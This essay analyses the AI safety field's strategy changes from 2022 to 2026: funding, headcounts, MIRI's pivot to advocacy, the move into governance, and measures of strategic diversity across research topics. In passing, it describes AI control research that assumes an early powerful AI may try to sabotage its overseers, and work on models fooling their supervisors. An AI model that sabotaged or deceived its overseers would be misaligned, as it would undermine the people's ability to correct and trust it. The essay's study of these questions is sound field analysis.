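# Correlated strategy changes and strategic diversity in the AI safety field

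## What does it mean for a field to switch strategy all at once?

AI safety is the field that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing severe harm, including human extinction. People in the field do three broad kinds of work. Technical researchers study how to train a model to do what its developers intend, how to test it for dangerous abilities, and how to work out what it is doing from its internal activity. Governance staff work on laws, standards and international agreements, and on the public bodies that would enforce them. Advocates try to change what voters and politicians want. Some organisations do more than one of these. The UK's AI Security Institute, for instance, is a government body that both tests models and advises on policy.

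The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 do technical work and 500 do other work. These numbers are rough because they rest on an intuitive guess for each organisation, based on team pages and LinkedIn profiles. They may also miss staff at large companies who work on safety only some of the time.

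Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026, but there are partial estimates. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks the people working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) number in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. Todd's figure is higher than the 2025 count, probably more because of differences in who qualifies as a safety researcher than because of growth.

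The money is easier to follow because so much of it comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion on track for 2026. The funder table in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which uses a slightly wider definition, adds up to about $570 million for 2025, including $409 million from Coefficient Giving, or around 70 per cent. The table's expected figures for 2026 put its share at a little over half, as new funders such as the OpenAI Foundation begin to give. Both shares are approximate because the table counts some grants twice and omits companies' spending on their own safety teams.

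### The vocabulary

A *strategy* here means a kind of work together with the assumptions under which it would reduce risk from AI. The assumptions matter as much as the work. For example, interpretability tries to understand a model by studying its internal mechanisms, while black-box evaluation tests the model's behaviour from outside. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024, the researcher Ajeya Cotra granted that interpretability might achieve more if breakthroughs came. She still favoured putting more effort into evaluations because she doubted there was time to wait for those breakthroughs. Someone who agreed with her about the science but expected to have another thirty years could reasonably choose interpretability.

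Cotra's argument depends on *timelines*, which are estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of capability. These estimates vary widely. At the time of the interviews, the median date for roughly human-level AI was 2047 in a survey of 1,714 respondents, while the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2031.

A *pivot* is an existing organisation's change of main strategy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, pivoted when it moved from technical research to advocacy. A *threshold* is the level of evidence or probability at which an organisation changes strategy. An organisation has a threshold, even if its leaders have never written one down, if some amount of evidence would be enough to change their strategy. Disagreements about thresholds often appear afterwards as complaints about how fast an organisation changed.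 Todd, for example, believes 80,000 Hours was too slow to recommend AI more strongly after ChatGPT changed the situation, which amounts to saying that its threshold was too high.

*Correlated switching* happens when many organisations change strategy in the same direction at about the same time. Two organisations showed this pattern on a small scale when they responded to the prospect of advanced AI arriving soon, though neither changed strategy completely. Coefficient Giving set up a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years, and 80,000 Hours widened its coverage of problems that would follow if artificial general intelligence came soon (*Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*).

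*Strategic diversity* is the spread of a field's people and money over strategies that rest on different assumptions. Twenty laboratories with twenty research agendas add little diversity if every agenda needs fifteen more years to produce results, because they all assume that much time is left. Coefficient Giving has some diversity within a single organisation, since its new team plans for short timelines while its other AI teams hedge across different ones.

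Finally, a *common error* is a mistake in evidence or in a model that many organisations share, so it does not average out. If ten forecasters each misjudge a date by a few years, some too early and some too late, their average will be fairly close to the truth, but if they all rely on the same faulty premise, averaging will not remove the error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found an error of this kind. Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the general public, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected faster progress than occurred, and they were only slightly off.

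A forecast that many people share can also be right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared survey forecasts for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7 per cent. The one large miss was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

### Four kinds of movement that look alike

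If a 2025 directory of the field showed a much larger share of people working on governance than a 2022 directory, that alone would not show that people in the field had changed their minds. Existing organisations might have pivoted, new ones might have entered, old ones might have closed, or all of them might have carried on as before while growing at different rates.

Organisations in the field have pivoted, entered, closed and grown. MIRI pivoted. PauseAI, an advocacy group, started in 2023, and the European Union's AI Office followed in 2024. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. According to Manifund, BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to the field, told readers in October 2026 that it had grown from 6 to 20 people in six months. Entry is by far the most common of the four changes in the 2025 lists, where roughly two thirds of the organisations were founded in 2021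 or later.

These four changes have different effects on the strategy that loses share. A pivot takes people away from it, as does a closure unless the staff continue the same work elsewhere. Entry and uneven growth need not take anyone away. Technical work doubled between 2022 and 2025 while its share of the field fell from about three quarters to a little over half, which could have happened without a single technical researcher changing jobs. Headcounts alone cannot show whether new governance organisations drew in people who would otherwise have done technical research.

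Directories can also mislead about which of the four took place. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists MIRI both as a technical organisation that closed in 2024 and as an advocacy organisation founded in 2024, so anyone counting rows would record a closure and an entry instead of one pivot. The end of the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker for small projects, is harder to classify. In August 2026 its parent organisation closed it and opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place, with a new head, while several of the old managers planned to keep making grants through other funds. Whether this counts as a closure, an entry or a pivot depends on whether one tracks the money, the name or the people.

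### Three causes of moving together

Even when several organisations have changed strategy at once, the reason remains open. They may have responded to a common signal, with each seeing the same evidence and drawing its own conclusion. They may have imitated one another. Or they may have faced common incentives, so that changing strategy benefited them more than staying with the old one, whatever anyone believed.

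One way to separate these causes is to ask what an organisation would have done in slightly different circumstances. If its leaders would have moved on the evidence alone, without knowing what others were doing, the cause was the signal. If they would have stayed put without others' example, it was imitation. If a change in the available grants would have sent them the same way without new evidence, it was incentives. Outsiders can rarely run this test, and the leaders themselves may not know the answer. Four interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that many in the movement do not think enough for themselves, and one of them, Ole Jorgensen, suspected "lots of people deferring when they don't even realize they're deferring".

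A small charity without a forecasting team may do well to give weight to people who study the question full-time. But when those people are themselves relying on someone else, many apparent opinions reflect the judgment of very few people. Several interviewees worried that the movement relied so much on a handful of prominent thinkers that if those thinkers were wrong, everyone else would be wrong too.

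In practice the causes are often mixed, and Coefficient Giving's explanation for its own acceleration has elements of all three. Its head of grantmaking cites rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue of the leading companies, and daily personal use of AI as direct evidence. In the same passage, the grantmaking head also cites many experts now expecting transformative AI sooner, which is a reason to move because others have moved. The third reason is financial, as Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be large enough to use it well.

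The funder's conclusion then becomes an incentive for everyone else. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety organisations, with a list of initiatives it wants to fund and support ranging from $200,000 to more than $200 million. A founder could pick an item from that list without any view on timelines. A dominant funder need not make a field uniform, because it can choose to pay for variety. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the organisation gave its grantees a lot of flexibility to explore different approaches when the field was very small. But that choice then rests largely with one organisation.

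### Why moving together is only sometimes a mistake

A simultaneous shift isn't always a failure of independent thought, because sometimes the world changes and the right response is the same for nearly everyone. AI safety research was once mostly theoretical, and several interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* considered this a mistake. Evan Hubinger, who defended the older work, pointed out that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Once such models existed, he thought, "the best work to do is all empirical". If he is right, a field that moved from theory to experiment within a few years was responding to a real change, and a laboratory that held back just to be different would have gained little.

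A field can also make a shared mistake by keeping its strategy, which is harder to notice because nothing changes. Three interviewees argued that the movement had long underestimated public outreach and policy. By their account, most people in AI safety considered governance a dead end for years and put their hopes in technical solutions. If that judgement was mistaken, the later growth of governance work was at least partly a correction, even if much of it came from imitation.

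The fact that organisations switched strategy at the same time does not show whether the switch was a mistake. That depends on what evidence was available when they switched, whether it supported the new strategy for most of them at once, and how much the field stood to lose if the evidence turned out to be bad. The last question is easy to neglect because no single organisation has to answer it.

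### Ten organisations and one benchmark

In a hypothetical field, ten organisations of equal size all do theoretical research on how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them. The research will take at least ten years to become useful. The leaders of each organisation therefore plan to drop it and help governments prepare emergency rules for AI companies once they are 50 per cent confident that extremely capable AI will arrive within three years. At present, they all put the chance at 30 per cent.

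Then an AI company publishes a startling result on a well-known benchmark, a test for comparing models. The leaders of all ten organisations read about it in the same week. They reason in much the same way and arrive at 55 per cent. Within a few months, all ten organisations have switched.

Suppose first that the result was informative, and extremely capable AI really is three years away. Then the switch was a success, because ten organisations are helping to write emergency rules while there is still time, and the research they gave up would have come too late. If some of them had waited for stronger evidence, they would have wasted part of the three years.

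Now suppose the result was misleading. The test questions had leaked into the model's training data, so the model had memorised answers it could not have worked out, and extremely capable AI is in fact fifteen years away. There was time for the theoretical research, but nobody is doing it. The ten organisations can switch back once they discover the mistake, but by then their theorists will have taken other jobs, and no group will have kept the work going for them to rejoin. It may also take a long time to discover the mistake, because outsiders who see ten organisations agree will tend to count ten separate judgements in favour of short timelines, when all ten relied on the same test result.

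The leaders had the same evidence in both versions and responded to it in the same way. None of them copied the others or was trying to win a grant. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own, but the field as a whole had come to rely entirely on one benchmark.

Suppose that only the thresholds differ, with five organisations switching at 50 per cent and the other five at 80. After the benchmark result, the first five switch and the others stay. This preserves half the theoretical research if the result was misleading, but it means half the field switches late if the result was informative. The protection is also limited, because a misleading result strong enough to carry everyone past 80 per cent would still move all ten.

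A field has a *shared threshold* when every organisation uses the same switching point, by agreement or by accident. It has *staggered thresholds* when organisations deliberately set their switching points at different levels. The question is which arrangement works better for a field when its members' shared model of the future may be wrong.

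## Did the AI safety field move to governance after 2023?

The growth of governance work after 2023 is the AI safety field's closest match to the example of ten organisations and one benchmark. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

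Governments responded within months. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met prominent safety advocates several times. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* traces the UK's AI Safety Institute and the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park to those meetings. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and the European Union opened its AI Office in 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. The EU's AI Act came into force that August.

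Everyone in the field could see this happening, but it is much harder to establish how many changed what they did because of it.

### The money

Itemised grants for AI governance, meaning grants with a stated amount and purpose, rose about 46-fold in five years, from roughly $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. The annual total was $1.5 million in 2020, more than doubled to $3.6 million the next year, and stood at $10.3 million in 2022. Technical safety still received more in 2023, at $24.6 million.

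The 46-fold figure makes the change look larger than it was. Governance grants were close to nothing in 2018, so almost any later sum would be many times larger. The series also skips 2019, when Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) committed $55 million over five years, about three times the 2023 total, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University.

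Funders were already moving money towards governance before the release of ChatGPT, which supposedly set off the move. Governance grants nearly tripled between 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was public for only the last month of that period. They then grew by about four fifths between 2022 and 2023. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in November 2022 makes these years harder to compare, because the fund had given about $18.7 million to named AI safety projects earlier that year.

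The governance figures above leave out the £100 million the UK put into the taskforce that became its institute. But much of what governments have funded since is technical. Grants for evaluations reached almost $97 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025, and most came from new public institutes in Canada, Australia and the EU. Some of these sums are multi-year budgets that governments have announced but not yet spent. Government funding does not by itself show that the field moved to governance.

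### New people or converts?

Non-technical staff grew about fivefold between 2022 and 2025 while technical staff doubled, which seems to give a simpler picture. However, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists founding dates, and adding up staff by those dates gives a different impression.

| Full-time equivalents | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for 2022 | about 300 | about 100 |
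| Active organisations in the 2025 lists | 604 | 489 |
| In organisations dated 2023 or later | 243 | 195 |
| In older organisations | 361 | 294 |

Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for about 40 per cent of staff at both technical and non-technical organisations, and the new technical organisations employ more people than the new non-technical ones. If people had rushed to found governance organisations at the expense of technical ones, new organisations should account for a visibly higher share of staff on the governance side.

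Nearly all the difference in growth comes from the older organisations. The technical ones have 361 people, compared with an estimated 300 in 2022, and the non-technical ones have 294, compared with an estimated 100. Either the older governance organisations almost tripled in three years or the 2022 estimate was much too low, and probably both are partly true. Several of the older organisations have broad remits, so the count depends on a judgement about how many of their staff to include. For instance, the list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there suggested that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the risks of very advanced AI.

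One piece of evidence does not depend on these lists. In 2022 the same analyst found 45 researchers who used the label "AI governance" on Google Scholar, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Some of them may have already been doing the work and adopted the label once it became useful, but a rise that large is hard to explain by relabelling alone.

The list of non-technical organisations contains one clear pivot, MIRI, with five people. Of the 195 people in recent organisations, 85 work for government bodies in the UK, the US and the EU. A civil servant who joins the EU's AI Office may never have considered a career in technical safety research. A technical researcher who left to start a policy institute would also appear as a new entrant in these lists, but there is no evidence in the numbers that such moves account for most of the growth.

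Sorting people by kind of work also ignores the assumptions behind their work. METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and the technical side of the UK institute together employ 100 of the 604 technical staff, and all three are listed as dating from 2023. Their work is technical, but it reduces risk mainly when a company or a government acts on the results. An engineer who tests models can therefore depend on much the same political conditions as a lobbyist who wants testing to be compulsory. If a strategy includes its assumptions, more of the field moved towards governance than the count of governance staff suggests.

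### MIRI's change of mission

MIRI has changed direction often. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality. He decided he was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making such systems safe. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in existential risk and good reasoning. In 2013 it moved to agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised agent would reason and decide, and in 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy research programme.

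In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed", so MIRI was looking for a new plan two years before ChatGPT. It began changing its strategy in 2023 and announced the new one early in 2024. The first priority was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand far better how to make it safe. Communications work would support that aim, and research would probably come third. If a halt was not yet possible, MIRI wanted governments to at least build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

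MIRI's leaders gave two reasons for turning to policy, and neither would have been enough alone. First, they had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, because research had gone slowly everywhere and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. Second, they had gained some hope in politics. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which argued for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in AI, had begun to warn about the risks in public. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a Senate forum by asking everyone present for their probability of doomsday. MIRI's leaders still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan they knew of.

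MIRI's move to advocacy looks like a response to evidence much more than to incentives. At the end of 2024 MIRI had about $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and its staff did not know whether the donors who had funded alignment research would also fund advocacy. An organisation seeking grants would be unlikely to change strategy before consulting its donors. Imitation is harder to rule out, because some of the evidence was that other people had changed their minds. But MIRI's leaders treated those changes as evidence of what had become politically possible, rather than deferring to other people's views of the risk.

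One MIRI staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that research was MIRI's real advantage beyond the short term and that technical work on safety standards would persuade regulators and AI companies better than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would only put people off technical research.

Technical research as a whole kept growing, so the second half of that prediction was wrong for the field. It was closer to right for agent foundations, the work that MIRI left. In the 2025 lists, MIRI had ten people in agent foundations before the pivot, while the three remaining groups had eight between them, and one of those groups has a single member. MIRI kept some alignment research going, but a change of mind at one small organisation was enough to remove a large part of a line of research.

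### Other pivots

Pivots by existing organisations are rare in the public record. There were about 11 between 2005 and mid-2026, even on a loose definition that includes Open Philanthropy's change of name, and three of them were MIRI's. By comparison, people founded 24 AI safety organisations in 2024 alone. A count of public pivots would miss a research group that gradually moved half its staff to policy work, because the group would have no reason to announce it.

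MIRI also made the clearest move in the opposite direction, when it gave up outreach to focus on mathematics in 2013. The UK and US AI safety institutes changed course too, but within government. The UK institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused more on autonomous cyberattacks, and the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year. 80,000 Hours also changed its focus in this period, but to AI in general rather than governance in particular.

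MIRI abandoned research for policy, for reasons that went back several years, but technical organisations did not generally do the same. A much larger number of people entered policy work as newcomers.

### The plan of 2024

Even without pivots, a field can end up depending on one set of assumptions if new and old organisations settle on the same plan. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, describes such a plan. Its author helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises in advance to stop or slow development if tests show that its models have become too dangerous.

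As of mid-2024, the plan was first to buy time. Companies would make conditional commitments of this kind, and evaluators would determine when the conditions were met. Developers would then build AI systems capable of useful research but still weak enough to control with fairly improvised methods. Those systems would help solve the technical and political problems that people could not solve in the time available. People had thought least about this last step, and many hoped to "wing it".

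The plan called for heavy investment in Anthropic, both as a place to do safety research and because it could set an example to its competitors. People in the field also worked on evaluations, on methods for aligning or controlling current models, and on research such as interpretability that AI labour might later speed up. These four bets were linked. If companies would not stop when an evaluation showed danger, evaluations would lose much of their purpose, and there would be no extra time to use AI for that research.

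One reader objected that this was "the Constellation Plan", after a Berkeley centre that houses many AI safety researchers, and not the whole field's plan. Lightcone, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, had spent much of its effort trying to make sure other plans went ahead too. The objection is a good one, because a central premise of the plan was that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, and MIRI and PauseAI were both working for a halt at the time.

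The author also claims that a majority of the field's talent, weighted by skill, now works at Anthropic, but only 40 of the 604 technical staff on the 2025 lists work there. That figure is probably too low, but the gap is so wide that the claim must depend heavily on how one weighs skill. Another reader thought it plausible that technical work had come to depend on closeness to the leading companies, but thought this was false for policy and public opinion. On this evidence, the field had an influential cluster with a common plan, and the cluster included people who had designed the company commitments the plan relied on.

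### How the governance bet turned out

The first big defeat came in September 2024, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill the public broadly supported. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them and be able to shut them down, and would have made developers liable for certain disasters. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and signed his own about removing barriers to American leadership. The following month, at the international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance rejected the emphasis on safety.

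Voluntary commitments weakened as well. Most companies that followed Anthropic wrote less demanding policies, many of which never mention ending a model's deployment. Anthropic later relaxed its own policy. *Have we already lost?* describes coming to think that such promises are unlikely to hold when each company makes them alone.

Other gains lasted. In 2025, California passed SB 53, a milder law that focuses on transparency. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Amendments that the EU provisionally agreed in May 2026 did not change those obligations. Most of the government institutes and company safety teams from 2024 still exist, and many have grown.

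Even the federal government has partly reversed course. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, a change Cameron (2026) called drastic in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The scheme is voluntary, though, and hard for outsiders to judge. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

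Also in June, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, which could put laws like SB 53 at risk. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the bill would also write existing federal programmes into law. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

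The public has been friendlier to regulation than Washington has, but this gives advocates little leverage. Americans are very sceptical of AI, mostly because of electricity use and jobs, and think much less about catastrophic risk. Leicht pointed out in early 2025 that people support safety rules when pollsters ask about them but don't list AI safety among the issues they care about most. AI was still rarely the main issue in the 2026 campaign, though it got far more attention than it had two years earlier.

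### A brief opening and a shared risk

The case for moving in 2023 is that the opportunity was real but brief, so anyone who waited for stronger evidence would have missed it. As Leicht explains, politicians then knew that they did not understand AI and wanted experts to brief them, so safety advocates could supply facts and warnings together. Two years later, most politicians had their own views, and their aides could quickly look up which side an adviser had taken on SB 1047.

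The move also seems to have done little harm to technical research, except in MIRI's old speciality. Technical staff doubled, and a keyword search for AI safety preprints finds about 430 from 2022 and about 3,800 from 2025. Some of that rise reflects the keywords becoming more fashionable, but a field short of researchers would not have grown like this.

The case against the move is that too much depended on a single political outcome. Many governance plans seem to have assumed, at least implicitly, that another Democratic administration would follow Biden's. When none did, the executive order, the American institute, the summits and the prospects for federal legislation all suffered together. Leicht thought that safety policy had ended up "Dem-coded enough to suffer political retaliation" but not important enough to Democrats for them to defend it. He partly blamed an early decision to persuade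 elites rather than the general public. PauseAI similarly complains, in an appeal for donations, that almost nobody has tried to build a mass movement. It has an interest in that conclusion, but Leicht, who thinks most attempts at public campaigning so far have gone badly, shares its diagnosis.

The case for entering governance is stronger than the case against it. The evidence in 2023 supported the decision, and most of the people who did governance work were not giup technical research for it. The criticism does apply to how the field went about it, because it could have sent just as many people into policy while relying less on expert briefings, voluntary promises and the goodwill of one administration. This probably would not have prevented the reversal of 2025, since a small field cannot decide an American election, but it might have left more allies in place afterwards.

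The policies and institutions that survived the change of government mostly had a separate political base. Trump could revoke an executive order on his first day in office, but he could not repeal a European regulation or close a British institute. Nobody knows yet how much the surviving measures have reduced the risk of catastrophe, and a testing institute or a transparency law may do little if companies ignore the results. But they kept some of the field's options open when the new government removed others.

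The next change of strategy could easily have brought a new shared risk, as Leicht's own advice shows. In 2025 he warned the movement against spending its political capital on state bills or strict enforcement of European rules, because he expected such fights to tie it to unpopular measures and achieve little. His reading of Washington was sound at the time. But by late 2026 much of the binding law on advanced AI had come from California and Brussels, and if every governance organisation had taken his advice, few would have been working on law in either place.

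## Has the field become less diverse?

By 2025 the AI safety field had almost three times as many people as in 2022. This growth could have spread people across more strategies or concentrated them in a few popular ones. Counting strategies is not enough to tell which happened, because a field with 970 people on one strategy and ten on each of three others is hardly more diverse than a field with only one strategy.

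The *effective number of strategies* takes into account how many people work on each strategy. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each strategy's share of the people. For four strategies of equal size, the sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the effective number is four. If one of the four has 97 per cent of the people and the others have 1 per cent each, the sum is 0.941 and the effective number is about 1.06. The sum is also the probability that two people picked at random work on the same strategy. Ecologists use this formula for species, and political scientists use it for parties.

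The result depends on the categories used, and people in a field can differ in their topics, assumptions, institutions or political positions. Staff lists can be used to measure diversity of topics roughly and diversity of institutions more accurately. They don't include political positions, and they indicate assumptions only to the extent that a topic implies them.

### Technical and non-technical work

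The simplest calculation uses the two halves of the field in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 300 | 604 |
| Non-technical staff | 100 | 489 |
| Shares | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.553 and 0.447 |
| Sum of squared shares | 0.563 + 0.063 = 0.625 | 0.305 + 0.200 = 0.506 |
| Effective number | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 2.0 with two categories, so on this measure the growth of governance work made the field about as diverse as it could be. The number rises as a minority strategy gains share, because the two shares become more equal, whatever people's reasons for joining. It would have risen even if everyone who entered governance in 2023 had been copying the same famous person. It starts to fall only when the growing strategy passes half of the field. If governance reached 75 per cent, the number would be back at 1.6.

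The 2022 figure is much less certain than it looks. One estimate in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023) averages 580 technical staff (range 125 to 1,848) and 100 governance staff (range 48 to 268), which would put the effective number at 1.3. The 2025 lists would instead put it at almost 2.0, with 386 technical and 294 non-technical people, if every organisation that existed in 2022 already had its listed size.

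Much of the apparent move towards an even split came from a longer list of organisations. The round numbers for 2022 come from *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), which names 12 non-technical organisations with 76 staff between them. The 2025 lists include 166 people at the same 12 organisations. Another 128 people work at older organisations that the 2022 list does not name, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Some of the growth was real, though. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research group, went from an estimated 10 people to 40.

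### Topics within technical research

The 2025 lists also sort technical organisations by topic. The table below compares those active in 2020 with those active in 2025.

| Topic | 2020 staff | 2025 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 80 (52%) | 190 (31%) |
| Interpretability | 0 | 122 (20%) |
| Evaluations | 0 | 100 (17%) |
| Language-model safety | 33 (21%) | 82 (14%) |
| Reinforcement-learning safety | 29 (19%) | 29 (5%) |
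| Agent foundations | 12 (8%) | 8 (1%) |
| Eleven smaller topics | 0 | 73 (12%) |
| Total | 154 | 604 |
| Effective number | 2.8 | 5.3 |

For 2020, the squared shares are 0.270, 0.046, 0.035 and 0.006. They add up to 0.357, and dividing one by that sum gives an effective number of 2.8. The same calculation for all 17 topics in 2025 gives a sum of 0.190 and an effective number of 5.3.

With this many topics, newcomers can lower the effective number of topics long before the one they join reaches half of the field. They raise it only if they join a topic whose share is smaller than the sum of all the squared shares, which was 19 per cent in 2025. Evaluations were still below that level, but interpretability had just passed it, so further hiring in interpretability alone would make the field slightly less diverse on this measure.

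The near-doubling since 2020 depends on some doubtful data. The table gives each organisation a single label, so all 40 people listed at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 safety teams there, working on subjects from AI control to model welfare. OpenAI's whole entry falls under language-model safety, so the table shows no interpretability staff in 2020, although Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI were publishing on interpretability that year.

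Each organisation also has the same size in every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. When a reader questioned the total for 2015, the analyst agreed that it was too high for this reason. Most groups that closed before 2025 are also missing. For example, Encultured AI, a small company, is on the 2022 list but not the 2025 list. These omissions probably make the earlier field look less varied than it was.

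The largest category in both years is "miscellaneous", which isn't a strategy. Leaving it out gives an effective number of strategies of 2.6 for 2020 and 5.1 for 2025. Treating each miscellaneous organisation as its own strategy gives 6.6 and 9.9. The effective number rises in every version, but its level depends heavily on how the miscellaneous organisations are counted.

The 2025 figure of 5.3 would also be lower if the lists covered more company staff. Arb Research estimates that over 500 people work "in some sense" on adjusting models' behaviour during or after training, mostly at AI companies. Adding 500 people to language-model safety would cut the figure to 3.0.

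### Assumptions behind the labels

Interpretability, evaluations and language-model safety are separate topics, but nearly all work on them assumes that experiments on today's kind of model will teach researchers something about much more powerful systems. Arb Research describes a small agenda called high-actuation spaces whose proponents doubt this. They point out that interpretability assumes a stable computational basis, namely linear algebra on graphics chips. If later AI runs on something different, interpretability tools may not work on it.

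The increase disappears if all the experimental topics count as one strategy, including the miscellaneous category, which the 2025 analysis describes as mostly empirical. If reinforcement-learning safety stays separate, the effective number falls from 1.7 in 2020 to 1.3 in 2025. If it is grouped with the other experimental topics, the effective number is 1.2 in both years.

This grouping also hides differences. Researchers on AI control assume that an early powerful AI may be trying to sabotage its overseers, and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway. According to Arb Research's summary, much of the work on adjusting models' behaviour assumes that a model will struggle to deceive people without practice. If models turned out to deceive easily, this would undermine that work far more than control research. If AI developers switched to a completely different kind of system, that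 could undermine both. A field's strategies can therefore differ in how vulnerable they are to one mistaken assumption while sharing a vulnerability to another, so no single number can measure the field's diversity.

The website for *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) comes a little closer to measuring assumptions, because it matches each research agenda to one or more of 13 problems that it might solve. Of the 128 matches, 79 concern just three problems: goals that carry over badly to new situations, AI that can fool its human supervisors, and human values that are hard to specify. Only three agendas address the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, although the review excludes policy work, where most effort on that problem would be. The matches cover only one year, so they cannot show a trend. An agenda with three researchers also counts as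 much as one with fifty.

### What shrank

Agent foundations is the only technical topic in the table that lost staff. Its share fell from about 8 per cent to about 1 per cent, mainly because the rest of the field grew. If MIRI had kept its ten researchers, the share would still have dropped to about 3 per cent.

MIRI (2024) explained in its June newsletter that its leaders had considered giving the agent foundations team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, before deciding to part ways with it. A MIRI staff member commented on the newsletter that the leaders did not have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, though the staff member still thought it was good that the work existed.

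One reader found this hard to reconcile with MIRI's new strategy. They argued that the point of halting AI development is to use the extra time, so an organisation that campaigns for a halt should want somebody to do the research. Another reader at first thought the decision was a serious mistake, because this kind of theory should be ready in case AI systems can soon help to develop it. After talking to the team, that reader came to think the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

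The team had no such organisation to join, and MIRI expected them to carry on as independent researchers. One member, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been unemployed for over a month and had set up a page for small donations while he looked for grants.

The 2025 lists also have no entry for independent researchers, whereas the 2022 estimate includes about 80 technical people outside the named organisations, some of them working alone. Demski was still publishing in 2025, and Arb Research lists eight other theoretical agendas with a total of 14 to 73 full-time equivalents. Some names appear under more than one agenda, so the true number is probably nearer the lower end. The staff lists understate how well the research has survived, though it is now more fragile.

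If all eight people remaining in agent foundations stopped work, the effective number for 2025 would fall only from 5.3 to 5.1. This is a serious weakness in a measure of protection against shared errors, because a very small group may be the only one whose work would still be useful if the majority's assumptions were wrong.

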